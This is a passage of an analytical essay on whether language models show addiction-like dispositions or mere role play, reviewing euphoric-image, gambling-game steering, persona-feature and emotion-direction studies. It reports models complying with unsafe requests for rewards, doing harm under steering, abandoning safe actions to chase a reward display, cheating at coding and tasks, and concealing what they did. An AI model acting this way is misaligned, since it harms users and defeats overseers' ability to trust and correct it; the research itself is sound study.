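This is good evidence that the models had a preference and acted on it once they learned where to find the euphoric option, but not that they were compelled, because they gave up nothing by going back to it. Similarly, someone who tries four unmarked taps and finds coffee, tea, salt water and vinegar will probably keep going back to the coffee for the rest of the day.

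Even the strength of the preference is uncertain, because by round 60 the conversation may contain dozens of the model's earlier choices, which it can copy. Copying wouldn't explain why a model first settled on the euphoric option, but it could make a mild preference look like a fixation. Researchers could check by secretly swapping the images behind the options halfway through. A model that prefers the images should switch options to follow them, whereas one that is copying its earlier choices should keep choosing the same option.

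In another experiment, the researchers paired unsafe requests with the promise of a euphoric image, the threat of an unpleasant one, or a neutral image. Complying involves something like a sacrifice, since models normally refuse such requests, and it resembles an addict breaking a rule to get a drug. The models complied most often when promised a euphoric image, but *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that the difference was usually no more than ten percentage points and in most cases below five.

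The images may also have increased compliance without acting as a reward. Williams describes an experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who trained a model to find rewarded squares in a maze and then identified a direction in its hidden state associated with reaching them. Adding that direction made models more likely to comply with requests, though nobody had promised them anything. Seeing a euphoric image could have a similar effect. Researchers could test this by showing the image before the request in some conversations and only promising it in others.

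In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered models along a direction derived from sentences about pain and offered them buttons that did harm, for example by deleting the user's photos. Some buttons also promised relief from the steering. The steered models chose the harmful buttons in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% when unsteered. They also pressed buttons that offered nothing in return, and when one model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues concluded that the steering had mostly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. If every button had promised relief, the models would have seemed to be doing harm to get relief, like an animal that gives up a lot for a painkiller.

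### A model that can dose itself

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, gave OLMo-2-32B, an open model, a choice like the one an animal has in self-administration experiments. They derived a direction from the difference between passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. They steered the model along this direction for two turns without telling the model what the "adjustment" did. Then they switched the steering off and gave the model two tools, one that applied the adjustment to its next reply and one that cleared it.

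When first offered pleasant steering, the model applied it in 13.5% of conversations, not clearly more than the 10% in conversations where it had not been steered, and it rarely used the tool in later rounds. When Berg and Kaiser imposed unpleasant steering at full strength, however, the model cleared it on about 35% of turns, compared with 4% to 5% for pleasant steering and about 7% for random steering.

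The model therefore acted to end one state but made little effort to obtain the other, the opposite of what we would expect if pleasant steering worked like cocaine. But two turns is a very short exposure. If a rat ignored the lever on its first day, we still wouldn't know much about what it would do after two months.

Another of their experiments makes it less clear that the model was responding to a state of its own. They steered models while the models processed descriptions of visits to one of two made-up places, then asked the models which place they would choose. Pleasant steering made a place more attractive, but in the three models tested it worked about as well when the description had a woman called Maya visiting as when it had the model visiting. The models apparently treated the place as good regardless of who had been there.

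### Training on a patient's choices

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, changed the models' weights rather than describing an illness in the prompt. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on 1,000 everyday situations, each with two healthy and two unhealthy responses. For an invitation to a party, one of the depressed responses was "I won't go. I'll just bring everyone down anyway." The model had to reply with only the number of an unhealthy response. Other copies learned to choose suspicious responses or healthy ones.

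The training also changed how Llama completed the sentence "I feel" with one word. The healthy version gave "grateful" a probability of 40%, while the depressed version's most likely words were "tired", "sad" and "nothing". Milano and Marocco gave the models clinical questionnaires and compared their answers with those of two more versions of Qwen, one trained to choose at random and one trained to choose any negative response. The questionnaire percentages are the average probability that Qwen gave to the pathological answers.

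| Responses that Qwen learned to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 13% | 15% |
| Depressed | 88% | 26% |
| Paranoid | 23% | 92% |
| Negative in general | 82% | 66% |
| Random | 32% | 36% |

The depressed and paranoid versions each scored high on the matching questionnaire and fairly low on the other, so the training had done more than make Qwen gloomy. But the depression questionnaire closely resembles the training task. Both require choosing a number from 1 to 4, and three passes through the data had trained the model to pick the number next to the unhealthy option.

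The sentence completions are better evidence, since they had a different format. But training had already exposed the models to some of this language. They only had to produce numbers, but the responses they read first contained self-blame and hopelessness. Training on random choices also changed the completions, by about two-thirds as much as training on depressed choices did.

### Bias or a permanent part

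Milano and Marocco conclude that the trained models have an intrinsic bias and aren't playing a role. They base this partly on a comparison with the original Qwen model, which they told to "act paranoid". Its answers were repeatedly interrupted by disclaimers that, as an AI, it wasn't really experiencing paranoia, and they often ended by recommending professional help. The trained model did neither, and when asked whether people were trying to harm it, it answered that its boss was giving it the silent treatment and that friends were spreading rumours.

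A language model has no boss, so the trained model was writing as a human being, like the Claude model that referred to "our bodies" when explaining sugar cravings. The training may have removed the disclaimers and left the role in place. The disclaimers may also have disappeared because a model that has practised answering with a bare number can lose the habit of adding remarks. Asking the healthy version to act paranoid would show whether it had lost that habit too.

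So the model may have learned to play a depressed or paranoid person in every context. That would still count as a standing disposition, as the Assistant's traits do. But it is uncertain whether the behaviour appears in every context, because the questionnaires and sentence stems all prompt the model to describe itself or other people. Milano and Marocco did not report giving the trained models a cheerful character to play, or arguing with them as Slocum and colleagues argued with models about false beliefs.

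*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes three tests for claims of this kind. Several measures should agree, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a trained model should still differ from the original when both have the same conversation history. The last test matters because a gloomy first reply can itself lead to a gloomy second one. The sentence completions do well on this test because each version of the model received the same opening and wrote only one word.

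None of these tests is relevant to compulsion, however. A model that picked the depressed response 1,000 times in training was doing what the training rewarded, and it lost nothing by continuing to pick it in the later tests.

### What rats show that these models don't

Neither induction reproduces much of what happens to rats on cocaine.

| Effect of exposure in rats | Four-option game with euphorics | Training on depressed and paranoid choices |
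|---|---|---|
| Intake escalates | No test. The models learned which option they preferred, but more exposure to the images need not have made them want more. | No test. |
| Behaviour changes over weeks | 100 rounds, with fixed weights. | A comparison of finished models, with no account of how the bias grew. |
| Some individuals become addicted and others don't | Three different models, with rates from 61% to 82%. | Two different models, and no sets of copies trained alike from different random starting points. |
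| Drug-taking returns after a break | No test. | No test. Milano and Marocco leave long-term stability and reversal open. |
| Seeking persists despite punishment | No test. | No test. |

The three models differ in size or generation, so their differences in the game are closer to those between species than to those between individual rats.

### Training on rewards

Milano and Marocco's models learned from answers that somebody had already marked as depressed, whereas a rat given cocaine changes because of the drug's effects on it. Che and Wu (2026) came closer to the animal procedure in *Greed Is Learned* by using reinforcement learning. Their models did tasks in a simulated world where a display, such as a bank balance or a score, showed how much the model stood to gain.

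After training, the models pursued the displayed gain in kinds of task they had not been trained on, even when this meant failing the assigned task. They also followed the display when Che and Wu changed what it rewarded. Models trained without the display stayed honest. The training contained nothing about safety, yet a trained model would abandon a safe action it otherwise always took if the display rewarded an unsafe one.

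Che and Wu call this "reward-channel addiction". Unlike the behaviour seen with the gambling games and the euphorics, it was produced by a particular history of rewards, and a similar history without the display did not produce it. That makes simple imitation of human text a poor explanation. But the models went back to the safe action as soon as the display was hidden. A rat that stopped poking the hole whenever the light signalled no cocaine would fail the test of persistence, and these models behaved in much the same way. They had acquired a strong preference for whatever the display rewarded. To test for more than a strong preference, researchers could leave the display in view and deduct points for following it.

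Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, found persistence that grew with training, though they weren't studying addiction. They trained models on recorded demonstrations of household chores, science experiments and online shopping, saving copies during training. They then gave each copy a situation from a demonstration but changed the instruction so that the recorded action was wrong. For example, if the demonstration chose a blue product, the new instruction might ask for red. In most settings, copies that had trained longer repeated the old action more often.

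One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This is more likely to be habit than a case of knowing better and being unable to stop, because the surroundings prompted an action that training had made routine. Liu and colleagues looked at single decisions and attached no penalty to the old action, so we don't know whether the models would have corrected themselves after a few bad results, as a rat acting from habit does.

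Researchers can rule out imitation of human text by studying agents that were never trained on any. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes small networks that learn to move around a simulated 3D world containing a "drug". Turning up a setting for addiction raised the share of time they spent at the drug from zero to between 63% and 78%, and they moved about as much as before. This shows that a network can be made to seek a drug without training on human text, but because the researchers induced the addiction directly through the setting, it doesn't show that ordinary rewards would have the same effect.

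Relapse is the least explored of the effects in the table. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's work on models that learned to cheat at coding. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports, according to the abstract quoted by thezvi, that further safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted elsewhere. Testing only in chat would have missed it. The same could happen with Che and Wu's models. Researchers could check by training them to ignore the display, then showing it again in a task unlike any used in the retraining.

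## Changing a model's internal state during a gambling game

Training changes the whole model, so it reveals little about which part produces a behaviour. Lee and colleagues changed parts of a model's hidden state while it was deciding whether to bet, which is closer to the laser experiments on rats and mice. They have published two accounts of this work, and they claim much less in the second.

### How the 2025 version arrived at 441 features

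In the September 2025 version, Lee and colleagues examined LLaMA 3.1 8B over 6,400 slot-machine games. The model went bankrupt in 211 and chose to stop in the other 6,189. The researchers looked for features that differed between the two groups, then tested whether changing those features changed the outcome.

1. They recorded LLaMA's hidden state at seven layers, 25 to 31, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the state at each layer into 32,768 possible features.
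2. They averaged each feature's activity over the bankrupt games and over the games where LLaMA stopped. Of the 7,594 features that were ever active, 3,365 differed reliably between the groups, by more than 0.3 standard deviations.
3. They put LLaMA back into a game situation, either a safe one or a risky one.
4. As it processed the text, they replaced a feature's value with that feature's average from one of the two groups.
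5. They let LLaMA decide, ran 30 trials for each condition, and checked whether the rates of stopping and bankruptcy had changed.

This is a form of activation patching, except that the new value is a group's average and doesn't come from one other run.

Patching had a reliable effect for 441 features, of which Lee and colleagues called 361 "safe" and 80 "risky". Patching the safe features raised LLaMA's stopping rate by 29.6 percentage points in safe situations and 28.4 in risky ones. In risky situations, it also cut bankruptcies by 14.2 points. The 29.6 figure is the rise in stopping, though the paper's summary wrongly gives it as a cut in bankruptcy. Patching the risky features lowered the stopping rate by six to eight points and, in risky situations, raised bankruptcies by 11.7 points. Lee and colleagues concluded that specific features directly control risk-taking in language models.

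Comparing games by how they ended is a crude way to find features for risk-taking, as Lee and colleagues point out in the 2026 version, because a player may stop after cautious play or after a lucky run. A player close to bankruptcy also has less money, so a feature that tracks a low balance would differ between the groups too. The safe features were mostly in layers 29 to 31, the last three in the model. Features this close to the output might increase stopping simply by making the word "Quit" more likely.

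Thirty trials is also a small number. If LLaMA's true stopping rate were 50%, a rate measured over 30 trials would typically be off by about nine percentage points. Researchers who test thousands of features this way will find some that seem to work only because of chance. Unless they measure the features they select again in new trials, they will overestimate the average effect of those features.

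### What the hidden state predicts about the next bet

For the 2026 version, Lee and colleagues added a second model, Gemma 2 9B, and tried to predict individual bets as well as how games ended. Their main readouts used the 200 most informative sparse features at layer 22. They first removed the part of each bet that was predictable from the balance and the round number, then scored the readouts by $R^2$, the share of the variation in held-out games that a readout accounts for.

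The readouts predicted the models' betting only weakly. For the share of the balance that a model bet on the slot machine, $R^2$ was 0.17 for Gemma and 0.11 for LLaMA. The highest $R^2$ among the main results was 0.31, for LLaMA's extreme bets in the investment game. The others were all below 0.3, including those from a third game, the mystery wheel, a kind of roulette in which the prompt ranks the zones but never gives the odds.

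Small mistakes in the method can inflate figures like these. Lee and colleagues show that when the test games leak into the correction for balance, the $R^2$ for predicting whether LLaMA would raise its bet after a loss on the mystery wheel rises from 0.29 to 0.78.

The hidden state contained some information that the record of the game lacked. For Gemma on the slot machine, the game log alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.14, the features 0.17, and both together 0.20. That extra information could help someone monitor a model for risky betting, even if the features don't cause the betting.

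In LLaMA, different features predicted betting in different games. Of the 200 features that best predicted the share of the balance bet in each game, any two games had at most 28 in common, compared with 112 to 135 in Gemma. This small overlap is hard to reconcile with the 2025 version's description of its LLaMA findings as "fundamental decision-making mechanisms".

### Adding and removing a betting direction

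Lee and colleagues used the model's own choices to look for a direction that could change its bets. They took slot-machine rounds in which the model chose its bet size and had no instruction to set a target. For each round, they estimated the expected bet from the balance and round number. They then selected the quarter of rounds where the model bet furthest above this estimate and the quarter where it bet furthest below. To get the direction $\hat{u}_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, they subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first and scaled the result to length one.

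They then added the direction at six consecutive layers, 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in LLaMA:

$$h \leftarrow h + d\,\sigma_\ell\,\hat{u}_\ell$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $d$ is the dose, and $\sigma_\ell$ is 3% of the typical length of the hidden state at that layer. If the typical length is 100, for example, a dose of 2 adds 6 units along the direction, and a dose of −2 subtracts 6. They made this change at every position in the prompt and throughout the model's reply.

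To remove the direction, they used ablation:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{u}_\ell)\,\hat{u}_\ell$$

Almost any change to a hidden state might affect a bet, simply because it disturbs the model. Lee and colleagues therefore added random directions of the same size, 20 for Gemma and five for LLaMA. For Gemma, they fitted a line to the share of the balance bet at each dose and compared its slope with the slopes for the random directions:

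$$z = \frac{\text{slope} - \text{mean of random slopes}}{\text{standard deviation of random slopes}}$$

They ran the same tests on two other directions. The sparse-feature readout relied on one, and the other tracked how much money the model had left.

| Direction | Rise in Gemma's bet share per unit of dose | $z$ for Gemma | Change when removed, Gemma | Change when removed, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
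| High bets minus low bets | 0.046 | 4.4 | −0.037 | −0.052 |
| Sparse-feature readout | 0.008 | 0.8 | −0.003 | −0.019 |
| Balance | 0.007 | 0.7 | +0.046 | −0.006 |

Only the direction from the model's own bets raised betting when added and lowered it when removed. Adding it to Gemma raised the bet by about 4.6% of the balance per unit of dose. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet from 0.066 of the balance to 0.028, and LLaMA's from 0.211 to 0.159. Removing the readout direction produced no statistically significant changes. Removing the balance direction made Gemma bet more, which suggests that the model's record of its remaining money normally restrains its betting.

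The evidence is stronger for Gemma than for LLaMA. At the strongest dose, LLaMA's result was almost four standard deviations above the random directions, but that estimate is rough because it uses only five random directions. Even if the betting direction were no different from a random one, it would have about a one in six chance of producing a higher result than all five. For Gemma, which was tested with 20 random directions, that chance would be one in 21.

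LLaMA also bet three-quarters as much after the removal as before, so most of its betting didn't depend on this direction. This matters because LLaMA was the model that kept losing everything even after being told that stopping was best.

The averages evidently count a decision to stop as a bet of zero, because the smallest allowed bet was $5 and Gemma's average of 0.028 would be less than $3 from a balance of $100. The fall could therefore come from smaller bets or from more frequent stopping, and the average doesn't show which. Each trial was also a single decision, made somewhere between the second and sixth rounds of a game, so we don't know whether removing the direction would keep LLaMA from going bankrupt over a whole game.

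The effect of the direction also depended on the situation. In a separate run on Gemma, adding it raised bets more after a loss than after a win. Gemma was also more sensitive to the direction when instructed to set a target, with a slope of 0.047 compared with 0.036 without the instruction, while an instruction to maximise the reward reduced the slope to 0.022. In LLaMA, the slope was steeper with the reward instruction than with the target instruction, but that difference was no longer clear once Lee and colleagues left out the strongest dose and replies they couldn't read.

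### When a readout changes the bet

Adding the readout direction had no clear effect on the bets at any dose, either at layer 22, where the readout was measured, or across the six layers where the other direction worked. But when Lee and colleagues fitted a readout to the raw hidden state, without splitting it into sparse features, adding its direction did change the bets. The average share rose from 0.034 at a dose of −2 to 0.206 at a dose of +3. The first result therefore does not show that readouts in general detect risky betting without controlling it.

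They conclude that the first readout failed because of the sparse-feature fit. They didn't compare the second readout with random directions, so the result needs a proper control. Still, it means that the failure of one readout is weak evidence about readouts in general, and that a method chosen for being easy to interpret may miss what the model uses.

Activation patching between prompts also gave a negative result. Telling Gemma to set itself a target raised its average bet from 5% of the balance to 22% and cut its stopping rate from 64% to 6%. Lee and colleagues copied the output of layer 22 from runs with this instruction into runs without it. Bets in the patched runs were 7 to 8% of the balance, not reliably different from the original 5%. The instruction must have affected the bets through some part of the model, so the result shows only that this patch at one layer didn't reproduce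 its effect.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. They studied human gamblers' tendency to take bigger risks while a loss is only on paper and smaller ones once the money has changed hands. They built a direction from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was on paper or final, and it also separated the two in new prompts.

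An increase of one standard deviation along the direction was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After Walsh and Barkett adjusted for the subject of the prompt, the amount at stake and similar details, the difference fell to 5 francs. When they steered the model along the direction, the median change in the wager was zero at every strength, and the average rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered forwards or backwards.

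This is good evidence that a state can predict a bet without controlling it, though the steering may have been a poor test. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model whether each outcome was final. It answered yes 14% of the time without steering and 20% with it. If steering barely changes whether the model treats a loss as final, it probably won't reveal much about how that judgement affects the bet.

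### Why the two versions differ

The 2025 version reported hundreds of sparse features that changed the outcome, while the 2026 version found that a direction built from sparse features did not change the bet. Both versions studied LLaMA, but nearly everything else about the experiments differed.

| | September 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt | An agent told to be rational and strategic, with the odds always stated | A player at a casino, with the odds stated in only some games |
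| LLaMA games ending in bankruptcy | 3% | 36% on the slot machine |
| Layers | 25 to 31 | 22 for the main readouts, 14 to 19 for the main slot-machine edits to LLaMA |
| Source of the features or direction | Bankrupt games compared with stopped games | Size of bets, after allowing for balance and round number |
| Change to the hidden state | Features set to a group's average | One direction added or removed |
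| Main outcome | Rates of stopping and bankruptcy | Share of the balance bet |
| Comparison | Safe features with risky features | Random directions of the same size |

Any of these changes could account for some of the difference, but it isn't clear from the papers which did. The 2026 version omits the earlier claim about the 441 features, but its edits neither confirm nor refute that claim because they don't repeat the earlier patches with the new controls.

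A fairly small experiment could settle what explains the original result. Researchers could patch the 441 features again in new games, patch the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers, and measure both stopping and bet size. If the random features raised stopping by close to 29 points, the original finding would be an effect of disturbing the model.

### Taking the direction to other games

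If the betting direction represents something general, it should affect other games too. Lee and colleagues tested this on Gemma with four directions. Three came from the amount bet on the slot machine, the rate of risky choices in the investment game and the rate of spinning the mystery wheel, and the fourth combined the other three. They used the angles between the directions to predict in advance whether each one would raise or lower the relevant behaviour in each game, which gave 12 predictions. They marked two as uncertain because the directions were nearly at right angles, and set a pass mark of eight out of the remaining ten.

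All three predictions for the mystery wheel failed, while all seven for the other two games came true. Gemma already spun the mystery wheel in 82% of rounds, so a direction had little room to raise the rate. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the results, and the test failed by the standard that Lee and colleagues had set themselves.

The successful predictions included some decreases. For example, adding the slot-machine direction made Gemma choose risky investments less often. The angles had predicted this, because in the investment game the direction for naming large amounts points largely away from the direction for choosing risky options. The test therefore supports the idea that the geometry of Gemma's hidden states predicts its behaviour, but it doesn't show that Gemma has a single tendency to gamble across all three games.

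The results for LLaMA were less consistent. Adding the slot-machine direction raised its bets on the slot machine, but the directions from the investment game and the mystery wheel had the opposite of the intended effect in their own games.

### What the betting direction might represent

The direction separates rounds with large bets from rounds with small ones. Those rounds may differ in several ways, so the direction could represent an urge to gamble or something much less interesting. Each possibility in the table predicts a different result in at least one experiment.

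| Possible meaning | A test that would help tell it apart | Whether anyone has run it |
|---|---|---|
| The size of any number | Ask how many dollars to keep, so that a larger number means a smaller bet. | Not with this direction |
| Earlier bets in the prompt | Build the direction from rounds with the same betting history. | No |
| Boldness | Add the direction during risky decisions that involve no betting, such as whether to take an unmarked mountain path. | Not with this direction |
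| A gambler's character | Add it in a conversation without a game, and ask about the speaker's job and weekend. | No |
| An urge to gamble | Offer a choice between a small fixed bet and a safe task that pays more. | No |

A direction that makes the model write larger numbers would raise its bets even if the direction had nothing to do with risk. This explanation is harder to dismiss in the investment game, because the prompt asks for an amount even with the safe option. That option returns the money in full, so a large number there need not mean a large risk.

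There is some evidence that the direction does more than this. Adding the slot-machine direction made Gemma spin the mystery wheel more often, and the choice between spinning and stopping doesn't depend on the size of a number. However, this effect was one of the two predictions Lee and colleagues had marked as uncertain, and they compared the slot-machine direction with only three random directions.

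Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested for a similar confusion. They steered four models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B, during two psychological tests of risk-taking. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. Some of the steering directions came from instructions that combine taking a risk with choosing a large quantity, such as an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible. When they removed the parts of these directions that matched cues such as quantity and task wording, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

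The same correction would be straightforward for the slot machine game. A researcher could find a direction for large numbers in prompts about topics such as rainfall or bus timetables, subtract it from the betting direction, and measure how much of the effect on bets remained.

Copying could also explain the result, because a round with an unusually large bet may well follow other large bets in the prompt. Lee and colleagues controlled for the balance and the round number when they built the direction, but not for those earlier bets. The direction might therefore partly represent large bets already in the prompt, which the model then repeats. If so, removing the direction would lower the next bet by interfering with copying.

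Boldness seems less likely, because the direction made Gemma choose fewer risky investments. Kocielnik and colleagues also built directions from their models' own decisions, much as Lee and colleagues did. Those directions strongly changed behaviour in all four models on the task they came from, but kept only 7% of their effect on the other task. If the betting direction is similar, it may control how much a model stakes on a slot machine and very little else.

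Adopting a gambler's character should change how a model describes itself, and perhaps its tone, as well as its bets. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions from descriptions of risk-loving people changed models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires in 31 of 40 comparisons, but didn't reliably change behaviour in any of 40. Directions from the models' own choices had large effects on behaviour and little effect on the questionnaires. By combining the two kinds, they could lower a model's self-reported willingness to take risks while increasing the risks it took.

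These results count against the idea that making a model see itself as a risk-taker is enough to make it gamble. They don't rule out that the model is playing a role that shows only in its bets, and a slot machine in a casino gives it an obvious one.

An urge to gamble should make a model give something up for the chance to bet, even when the stake is small and the model doesn't have to choose a number. Nobody has reported this for the betting direction. Lee and colleagues also tested their direction only in games that lose money on average. A further test could vary the odds, much as Chen and colleagues stimulated their rats both with and without the risk of a shock. If adding the direction raised bets just as much on a machine that favoured the player, then the direction probably controls the size of the stake and explains little about why a model keeps betting when it is losing.

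## Whether a causal feature can tell a disposition from a role

When Lee and colleagues added the betting direction to Gemma's hidden state, its bets rose, and when they removed it, its bets fell. It is tempting to conclude that the gambling belongs to the model and is not imitated. Spelled out, the argument would be:

1. Changing a feature inside the model changes its behaviour.
2. So the behaviour has a cause inside the model.
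3. Imitation has no cause inside the model.
4. So the behaviour is a disposition and not imitation.

The step from 1 to 2 is usually sound, apart from some technical failures, but premise 3 is a problem. A model playing a gambler has to compute in its hidden states what a gambler would do next, so disrupting those computations will change the performance.

A prompt can affect the reply only through the model's hidden states, and steering may directly set those states to what a different prompt would have produced. So if steering changes a behaviour while the prompt stays the same, that does not show that the behaviour comes from the model itself rather than from a performance.

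### Steering a model into a role

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide a direct counterexample to premise 3. They had three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, and averaged the hidden states for each character. They then subtracted the average across characters from the average for the models' ordinary replies, which gave a direction that runs from role play towards the default Assistant.

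To test it, Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. A model usually takes on such a role without giving up its own identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they steered it further, it called itself C-17 and wrote that it prayed to "the god of the code".

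So an intervention on one direction can cause role play. Steering the opposite way, towards the Assistant, made the models less likely to go along with prompts that cast them as, for example, a violent extremist. This doesn't show that Qwen had a standing disposition to be Alex Carter.

A model's position along this direction also depends heavily on the user's latest message. In long conversations, the content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, as one would expect if the model were playing a role in response to cues.

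### One feature, two explanations

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment makes the problem harder, because the same feature appears in both a temporary role and a lasting change. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o to give bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance. The copies then behaved badly in other areas, and one suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

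To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose average activity had risen most after the training, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the retrained copies suppressed their misalignment.

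In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) that instruct the model to adopt a persona. An unmodified model that follows such a prompt is role-playing, but a retrained copy that recommends bank robbery to someone who hasn't mentioned a villain has something closer to a standing disposition. Because the feature is active in both cases, showing that it controls the behaviour doesn't distinguish a disposition from a role.

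There is good evidence that such features come from stories about villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they traced the features back to a million web documents, they repeatedly found stories about villainous characters and domination. Some of the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues trained also named the part they were playing, such as a "bad boy" persona.

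Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, have the same ambiguity. The method, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), turns a written description of a trait into a direction, again by subtracting one average from another. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy track and control changes from both prompting and further training. The vectors are therefore useful for suppressing a trait, whatever its source, but much less useful for identifying that source.

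### Emotions taken from stories

Features that affect what a model chooses as well as how it talks might give clearer evidence. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each with a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the hidden states for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

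The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and scored the activities with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the directions that had better predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them more, with a correlation of 0.85.

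This is unusually good evidence that a signal which predicts a choice also influences it, a test that some of the gambling readouts failed. But the directions came from stories about invented characters, and they track whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whether it is the user's or the Assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that represented the Assistant's mood, though they note that the model could keep track of a mood by looking back at earlier text. A direction can therefore strongly affect the Assistant's choices without being a lasting state of the Assistant.

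Part of the evidence for these directions can also be reproduced with a much simpler method. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used stories of the same kind, but gave each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context and averaged the lists. This method picked the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% by guessing. The result weakens the evidence from readouts, but it doesn't account for the effects of steering.

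Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that steering shows the model uses these representations. But a model that predicts human text needs to represent fear to write about frightened people, and a feature that helps it predict text will also affect the text it writes. Zare would want to see a state that tracks the system's own history and that the emotions in its training data don't fully explain. Addiction researchers similarly look for changes that depend on an animal's history.

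### What a successful experiment is worth

A likelihood ratio makes the problem exact. It is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{standing disposition})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{role play})}$$

To update our opinion, we multiply the odds we started with by this ratio.

Suppose we think a standing disposition and role play are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A researcher adds the betting direction during a casino game and the bets go up. If this would happen 90% of the time under either explanation, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds don't change even though the researcher now knows how to raise the model's bets. Running the same experiment on a hundred more casino prompts wouldn't help, because each result would multiply the odds by 1 again.

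*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes a real case with much the same structure. Steering Claude with the "desperate" direction made it cheat more on tasks. Something that works like desperation may drive the cheating. Or the direction may represent a type of situation, where an agent is running out of options, and look emotional because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering would increase cheating under either explanation.

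Peiris suggests looking at episodes in which a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, hid what it had done. Anthropic had reported which sparse features were active in those episodes but had not reported emotion measurements. If the emotion directions were flat while the features for concealment were strongly active, emotions would be a poor explanation of the concealment.

For loss chasing, a researcher could get a more informative ratio with an experiment like this:

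1. Find a direction for the gambler's character by comparing the model's hidden states when it describes itself as a gambler with its states when it describes itself as other people. Nobody places any bets at this stage.
2. Have the model play the game in roles unrelated to gambling, such as a nun, an accountant and a bus driver.
3. Remove the gambler's direction throughout, and see whether the model still chases its losses.
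4. Remove the betting direction as well, and see whether the chasing stops.

Say that a model with a standing disposition would keep chasing at step 3 and stop at step 4 in 60% of such experiments, and that a model playing a gambler would do so in 10%. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

| Result | Probability with a standing disposition | Probability with role play | Ratio | Chance of a disposition, starting from 50% |
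|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction in a casino game raises the bets | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| The model passes the four-step experiment | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| The model fails the four-step experiment | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

Someone more sceptical, who started with odds of 4 to 1 against a disposition, would end up at 6 to 4 in favour after a pass, a probability of 60%.

In step 3, the model must chase losses on its own. If the researcher only added the betting direction in each role, a direction that made the model write larger numbers would give the same result, because it would also raise the nun's bets.

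The figure for role play is above zero because a single direction may not capture a whole character. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions derived from self-descriptions had no reliable effect on behaviour, so removing one might leave the gambler character intact. A simple check is to ask the model to play a gambler after the removal. If it still does so convincingly, the removal has failed.

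A model with a real disposition could also fail the experiment, because steering directions often have different effects in a new task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested steering directions for writing traits on summaries and emails, and found that their effects differed markedly from those in the setting where the directions were derived.

Existing experiments can supply rough probabilities of this kind. In the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, models with light training to play a historical figure defended a false claim 14% of the time, and emergently misaligned models did so 56% of the time. If the first group is role-playing and the second has a lasting trait, one successful defence has a ratio of 4. But models with deeper character training defended their claims 62% of the time, and against them the ratio falls to 0.9. The answer therefore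 depends on what kind of role play one is trying to rule out. (The groups faced different claims, so neither ratio is exact.)

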